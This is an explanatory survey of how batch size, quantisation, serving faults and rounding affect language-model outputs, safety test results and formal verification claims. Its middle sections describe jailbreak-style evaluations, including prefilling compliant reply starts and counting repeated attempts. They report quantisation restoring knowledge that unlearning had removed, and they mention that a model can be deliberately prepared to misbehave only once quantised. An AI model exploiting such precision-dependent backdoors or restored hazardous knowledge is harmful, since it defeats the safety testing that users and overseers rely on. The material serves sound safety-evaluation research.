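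Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different replies to the same prompt because the batch size varies. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in a random order, but the lab found that this order has no effect when a model writes a reply, and that repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU gives identical bits every time. With few requests to process, a kernel may split one long sum across several processor cores and add up the partial totals at the end, while with many requests it keeps each sum on one core. Floating-point addition is not associative, so the results differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the reply.

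The remedy is to split every sum the same way whatever the load. For example, a sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With kernels that do this, all 1,000 replies were identical. The kernels were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test load of 1,000 short replies from a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving language models, adopted the same approach.

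Repeatable output lets a tester reproduce a failure, but only on the same hardware and software version, since a different build may give different output.

### Faults that the evaluations missed

Small rounding differences are normal, but a serving system can also have faults that ordinary tests may not detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that made Claude's replies worse in August and early September 2025.

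One fault sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Another fault, a wrong setting, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so a few users who wrote in English found Thai characters in the reply.

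The remaining fault began with mixed precision. The model calculated next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler could carry out some steps in binary32 because the chip runs those faster. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and that token was dropped. In a simplified example, the most likely token has probability 0.301, which bfloat16 rounds to 0.30078125. If one step finds the maximum in binary32, and the next keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least that maximum, the program discards the most likely token.

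Engineers had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a compiler fault that made a fast routine for finding the most likely tokens return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after the routine and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the routine with an exact one and moved some other operations to binary32.

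Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting. The company says this was because its tests were noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A fault that depends on batch size is also easy to miss if the model is evaluated and served at different batch sizes. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run tests continuously on its production systems.

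### What 4-bit rounding does to refusals

Quantising the weights changes a model more than a new batch size does, and anyone can do it when the weights are openly available. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantised copies, using the same prompts for both. In the forced-start setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the free-start setting, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a request to avoid a refusal, and began the reply itself. A separate language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

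The table gives the change in the share of compliant replies, in percentage points, from bfloat16 to the default 4-bit build.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant, and they have opposite signs. Kaya labelled 400 pairs by hand and counted many harmful replies that the judge had missed. By those labels, the shift for Qwen2.5-3B was 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6 to 33. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

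Kaya ran the same comparison with 8-bit builds to see how much the labels change when the model has hardly changed. In the forced start, between 3% and 10% of the labels differed from the original's, but roughly as many changed in each direction, and no rate changed significantly. We can therefore conclude little from a single prompt that a quantised model answers and the original refuses.

To test whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise of equal size. Some of these altered models shifted by up to 7 points, but in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. Scaling the real rounding error up or down changed the behaviour roughly in proportion, and reversing its sign gave estimates of the opposite sign. So the shift seems to come from the particular rounding error of each build,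 and two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently.

That would help to explain why audits disagree. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while text quality improved, held steady or fell only slightly. Seven of the ten were AWQ or GPTQ builds, of which Kadadekar tested eleven. Refusals fell by 23 points in Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, whereas Kaya's AWQ build of the same model showed no significant shift on jailbreak prompts. The two audits also used different prompts and conversion software, so rounding error may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

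Other formats had little effect. Kadadekar's matrix includes 22 builds in formats from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M, which are popular for running models on personal computers. As scored by a judge model, no build's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points, though one Q4_K_M build still failed the audit's overall check. In Kaya's study, Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in the two cases where the default 4-bit build had produced one.

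Engineers often check a quantised model by measuring how well it still predicts text. In Kaya's study, adding only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B left that measure almost unchanged, but the model's rate of compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. Kadadekar's ten cases likewise passed, or nearly passed, a quality check, so neither measure can replace a safety test on the quantised model itself. Someone can also deliberately prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once quantised.

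### Forgotten knowledge that returns

Quantisation has its largest effects on unlearning, which is further training to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as a copyrighted book, private data or instructions for making a weapon. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six common unlearning methods to models that had learned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then asked the models questions about the text. With the methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they should have lost before rounding, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits.

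This happens because these methods change each weight very little, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8, so that the 4-bit values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.3200 to 0.3201. Both round to 0.3, so the quantised model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. A change of 0.0001 moves a weight across a rounding boundary only about one time in a thousand. This fits *QUAIL* (2026), which reports that more than 99.9% of weights round to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning. At 8 bits the values are 16 times closer together, so the same change moves about one weight in sixty across a boundary. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives this finer spacing as the reason 8-bit rounding often preserves unlearning.

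Later work confirmed the effect but found that its size varies. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from about 13% to 54% on the news articles. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested hazardous biological knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and 4-bit rounding restored at most about 7 points of accuracy. The weight updates in that study were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest gap between 4-bit values. The methods that survived rounding did so mostly because they had removed very little. The effect may also depend on how the build stores the changes. *DurableUn* (2026) reports the effect when rounding a small add-on set of weights that held the unlearning, and notes that a model with the add-on merged into its main weights behaves differently.

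Several groups have tried to keep unlearning effective after quantisation. Wang and colleagues simulate rounding during training. For one common unlearning technique, the score for remaining knowledge was 27 at full precision and 51 at 4 bits. Their method lowered the 4-bit score to 33, but it also lowered the score for knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, from 46 to 39. Sadhu and colleagues push each changed weight far enough to reach a different 4-bit value, and in their main test rounding then lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 4 points. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the largest rise in any of four memory scores after 4-bit rounding was 9 points, to 29, while a model trained without the text to be forgotten scored 35 on the same measure. Methods of this kind may solve the problem, but showing that one has worked requires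 testing the quantised model.

### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a build gives no harmful reply to 3,000 prompts. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 prompts the bound is 0.1%, which would still allow 1,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. It applies only to the build tested and to prompts like those in the set. It is also valid only if the prompts are independent, so 3,000 replies from running 30 prompts 100 times each would not justify it.

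A separate question is whether any of many attempts at the same prompt succeeds. For *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a researcher sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each and, by an informal count, about 42% of the requests succeeded at least once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Where users can try again, a tester should report both the success rate per attempt and the share of prompts that succeed at least once.

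Comparing two builds takes more data than people tend to expect. Suppose one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 2%. If the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and should detect a real difference 80% of the time, each build needs about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.0295}{0.0001}\approx2{,}300$$

prompts. Telling 1% from 1.1% would take about 163,000.

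Sending the same prompts to both builds can reduce the number. The comparison then depends only on prompts where the two labels differ. If these make up a share $d$ of all prompts, detecting a shift of size $\delta$ takes about $7.85\,d/\delta^2$ prompts:

| How the labels of the two builds differ | $d$ | Prompts to detect a shift of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure of the better build is also a failure of the worse one | 1% | About 800 |
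| The two builds fail independently, at 1% and 2% | 3% | About 2,300 |
| Labels change as often as the most variable 8-bit builds in Kaya's forced start | 10% | About 7,900 |

The same formula shows how large a shift a finding of "no significant shift" could miss. For two of Kaya's models, about 18% of the 562 forced-start labels changed at 4 bits, so the test could reliably detect only shifts of about 5 points or more, and smaller ones may well exist. Testing many builds also makes a misleading result by chance more likely. To claim with 95% confidence that five builds all fail on less than 0.1% of prompts, a tester needs to run about 4,600 prompts on each build without a failure.

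### A procedure for several builds

1. List every build in use, with its weight and activation formats, the quantisation method and any sample text, the hardware, the versions of the kernels and the compiler, and the range of batch sizes. If other people quantise the model, include the formats they are most likely to use.
2. Choose the prompts and the smallest shift that would matter, then work out the number of prompts from that shift.
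3. Run the same prompts on the reference build and on each of the others. Include an 8-bit build or a second run of the reference as a control, so that ordinary variation is visible.
4. Send the prompts through the real serving system at normal load, since some faults occur only at certain batch sizes.
5. Repeat after every change, including changes that seem to have nothing to do with the model. The faults that Anthropic described came from routing, a server setting and the code that picks tokens, and in none of them had anyone altered the weights.

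If there are too many builds to test fully, a quick screen can show which to test first. Kadadekar measured how far the wording of each build's refusals had drifted from the original model's. This screen sent all ten dangerous builds to full testing and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised builds. It was tuned on those same builds, so it would need to be recalibrated for use elsewhere, and Kadadekar does not offer it as a replacement for safety tests.

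### What system cards say about the tested build

Developers publish safety results in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, though Fable has stricter safeguards. Each section identifies the product evaluated and, unless it specifies otherwise, reports results from the final snapshot of training. But the card's general description of its evaluations doesn't give the number format or hardware. In 2025 Anthropic served Claude on three families of chips and aimed for the same quality on all of them, so even one snapshot can correspond to several builds.

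Evaluators sometimes test one configuration and infer the result for another. When Anthropic released the previous pair of models in June 2026, it measured misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable when only the safeguards around the model differ, but it would be much weaker for a 4-bit copy, whose weights are different.

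OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its main tests of harmful requests ran without the safeguards used in the product. The card's scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, so they can differ from the scores published at launch. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI revised the card's values for HealthBench, a test of medical answers, to correct a misconfigured evaluation.

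Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also changed Astra's hallucination rate and four other figures in its launch post within hours. A spokesperson told the magazine that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with "the exact checkpoint, scaffold, and evaluation run". Differences of that size between two published scores are therefore hard to interpret. Anyone applying a card's refusal rate to the model behind a particular service should ask the developer about the number format, the hardware, the test date and whether the prompts went through the production system.

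## Choosing which network a safety claim is about

A refusal rate describes one build of a language model, whereas a robustness proof usually describes a function on the real numbers. The writer of a safety claim has to choose between the two, which determines what evidence can support the claim and which later changes void it. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) starts from the premise that any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model. It describes narrowing the gap between a model and a physical machine by moving either the model closer to reality or reality closer to the model. For a neural network, an engineer can analyse the rounding or build a system whose rounding is easy to analyse. Many researchers do neither and assume the gap is small.

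### The case for the idealised network

Murray names seven verifiers that assume the network computes in exact arithmetic. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, came first and second in the 2025 competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The competition's properties are also written as formulas about real numbers, in a language called VNN-LIB, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

A claim about the idealised network is attractive mainly because one proof can serve many builds. If a developer runs the same weights in 20 builds, comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons. Bounding how much each build differs from the idealised network takes only 20 bounds, and one bound often covers several builds. The mathematics is also easier, because in exact arithmetic an analyst can regroup sums, cancel $x$ against $-x$ and use a Lipschitz constant. None of these steps is safe after rounding. Murray's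 certifier for deployed networks still uses the idealised network's Lipschitz constant.

A proof about the idealised network may not hold for the deployed one, though. Murray considers the certificates of ordinary binary32 classifiers sound in practice, but only because their rounding errors are tiny. The exact-arithmetic certifier does not check the size of these errors, which is why it also approved the altered networks. It is therefore reasonable to rely on a large margin only after bounding the rounding error, which is already most of the work of proving the claim for the deployed network.

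### The case for the deployed network

Szász and colleagues argue that verifiers should target the deployed network because it is a different mathematical object from the idealised one. They write the idealised network with weights $\theta$ as $f(x;\theta)$ and the deployed one as $r(x;\theta,\mathcal E)$, where the environment $\mathcal E$ includes the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order of operations. If the order can change from run to run, $r$ is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability, and a robustness claim has to hold for all of them.

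The deployed network is the one that steers the car or answers the user, so any failure a tester finds by running it is real. All questions about its outputs are also decidable in principle, though bit-exact solvers can answer them only for small networks.

The more serious objection is that a proof about one build no longer applies when the build changes. If a library update changes the order of additions, an engineer has to run the proof again. The first complete bit-exact verifier needed about nine hours per image at 10 bits. At that rate, repeating the proofs for 1,000 images would take one machine about a year. Szász and colleagues accept that practically sound verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the environment, and they do not offer such a verifier.

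Cordeiro and colleagues would ideally verify the actual program. They consider it equally acceptable to verify the idealised network and then show that the guarantee extends to the implementation.

### Making the two networks agree

Another option is to change the system by converting the network to fixed-point arithmetic. A proof then carries over to every chip that follows the same integer rules. Szász and colleagues note, citing Lohar and colleagues (2023), that the rounding error of fixed-point arithmetic also has a known bound. Boche and colleagues proved that integers remove most Type 1 and Type 2 failures. But the converted network is a new one, so engineers have to repeat the accuracy and safety tests they ran on the original.

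Deterministic kernels make a build's output repeatable, but it still differs from the idealised output. *TAO* describes a way to check someone else's computation without deterministic kernels. The method accepts results within a tolerance based on rounding bounds and measured errors, and uses a dispute procedure to trace a disagreement to a single operation. This can show that a provider ran roughly the agreed network, but not that every machine gives the same label, because two results within the tolerance can fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary.

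Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024), in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, look to new hardware instead. They ask which kind of computer could meet legal demands for transparency, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, and conclude that for inverse problems an idealised BSS machine could give guarantees that a Turing machine cannot. They add that the decisive question is whether anyone can build analog hardware with these benefits, and that analog computing has no generally accepted mathematical model. Current analog chips, with their 6 to 12 bits per device, are further from exact arithmetic than binary32, so this is the least practical option for now.

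For some tasks, the safety claim need not depend on the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts: a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier may check each output instead of the AI itself. In one example, a language model translates a program from one programming language to another, and the verifier proves that the translation behaves like the original. If a rounding error in the language model produced a bad translation, the verifier would reject it, so the safety claim depends only on the verifier and the specification. This requires a written specification, which Dalrymple and colleagues admit is hard to produce for a requirement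 such as "never give harmful advice".

### What each kind of claim needs

Safety claims about networks come in several logical forms, and rounding affects each one differently.

| Claim | Usual evidence | What it takes to carry the claim across |
|---|---|---|
| "Some network can do this" | A construction for the idealised network | Check that its weights fit the format and that it tolerates rounding at the required input length |
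| "No network of this kind can do this" | A proof about all real weights | Prove it again for rounded arithmetic, or bound the rounding error and require a margin |
| "This network is robust here" | A certified margin for the idealised network | Check that the margin exceeds twice the largest score error $E$ |
| "This model rarely does that" | A test of one build | Show that other builds give nearly the same answers, or test them too |

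A construction transfers to finite-precision networks when it tolerates small numerical errors. Brösamle and Eckstein's bfloat16 simulation of a Turing machine tolerates them because the network corrects its values after each layer. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction relies on a weight with infinitely many digits, so rounding breaks it.

An impossibility result for an idealised network may not hold for a rounded one, and vice versa. An idealised linear network cannot compute XOR, but a rounded one can. A network whose numbers have a fixed number of bits cannot store an arbitrarily long stack, but an idealised recurrent network can.

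A claim that a network is robust needs different evidence from a claim that its failures are rare. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) separates worst-case guarantees, which cover every allowed input, from probabilistic ones. Statistical checks can miss rare events, and they depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold in practice. Their results are also easy to overstate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But if the true rate were exactly one in a million, this would still happen 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three in a million miles.

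### Which conclusions survive rounding

A conclusion about the real-number network also holds for the implemented network if it rests on an inequality whose margin is larger than the rounding error. Conclusions that depend on exact equality, such as a tie, a symmetry or two terms that cancel, need a separate argument.

Suppose that every score in every build is within $E=0.02$ of the idealised score. A tester finds an input for which a wrong class leads by 0.1 on one build. In exact arithmetic that lead is at least $0.1-2E=0.06$, and on any other build it is at least $0.1-4E=0.02$, so the failure occurs on every build. If the wrong class had led by only 0.05, the failure would still be certain on the tested build and in exact arithmetic, but it would not be guaranteed on other builds.

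The same bound limits how much failure rates can differ between builds. Two builds must agree on every input where one of them has a lead above $4E$, here 0.08. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of 10,000 test images, and its top class leads by 0.08 or less on 0.5% of them. Any other build's error rate on the same images lies between 0.5% and 1.5%. This does not work for a language model, because nobody has a useful value of $E$ for one. A tester has to run the other builds instead.

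Proofs about the deployed network do not automatically apply to the idealised one either, because they cover only the inputs that its number format can represent. The idealised network also accepts the real numbers in between. This rarely matters for safety, because the deployed network never receives those inputs.

### One claim written three ways

Murray's binary32 classifier for handwritten digits labels a test image $x$ as a 7. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

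- **For the idealised network.** "In exact arithmetic, the function defined by this weights file labels every image within 0.3 of $x$ as a 7." This assumes that the certifier is correct. Changing any weight voids it, and so does converting the weights to bfloat16, because the result is a new function. New hardware cannot void the claim, but the claim also promises nothing about any program.

- **For one build.** "This program, with this weights file, these library versions and one processor thread, labels every binary32 image within 0.3 of $x$ as a 7." This assumes a known and fixed order of additions, rounding rule and treatment of very small numbers. A library update or a second thread can void it, and on some systems so can a larger batch.

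- **For a family of builds.** "Every program that loads this weights file, uses ordinary matrix multiplication and rounds each binary32 operation to the nearest number labels every binary32 image within 0.3 of $x$ as a 7, whatever the order of additions." This assumes that the chip computes the activations exactly and keeps denormals. Winograd convolution, merged operations and bfloat16 weights all fall outside the family.

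The family claim is the most useful of the three, because it implies the claim for each build in the family and still holds after many software updates. However, Murray's machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, and for other orders Murray relies on a standard textbook bound. TensorFlow replaces denormals with zero in binary32, so it needs slightly different constants, which Murray derives but has not machine-checked.

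The table shows how many of 10,000 test images Murray could certify for the idealised network and for the family.

| Classifier | Idealised network | Family of builds | Family, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 9,574 | 9,550 | 9,565 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 4,612 | 1,890 | 3,295 |

The last column adds Murray's binary64 measurements. It still covers the whole family because the measurements only improve the estimate of the idealised network and the rounding allowance around it holds for any order of additions.

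Rounding error grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images are large compared with the change that the claim allows. The ratio of image size to allowed change is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for handwritten characters. Network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10, because a character classifier with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points. In binary16, the certifier could not certify any image for any of the models.

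### What published proposals assume about arithmetic

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) builds the choice of arithmetic into the software. A user defines a network once in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and can then interpret the definition over the real numbers, binary32 or intervals. The proof does not cover the fast GPU routines, which the system treats as unverified. George and colleagues warn that a certificate for the wrong exported network is still valid, but for a different computation.

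The standard file formats leave more unspecified. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its one-sentence description of convolution states only that the operator takes an input and a filter and "computes the output". They also compare two newer specification languages, CAISAR and Vehicle. In their examples, pixels are 64-bit floating-point numbers in CAISAR and fractions in Vehicle. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems.

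Proposals for whole AI systems cover hardware more than rounding. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls for scrutiny of the trusted computing base, meaning the compilers and proof software that a proof relies on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes research toward chains of verification from the hardware upward. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss sensors and processors with proofs that extend down to the physics, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Their main text does not specify a number format or a rounding rule for the neural network. But they argue that developers should state every assumption behind a safety guarantee so that regulators can challenge it, and the number format and rounding rule are among those assumptions.
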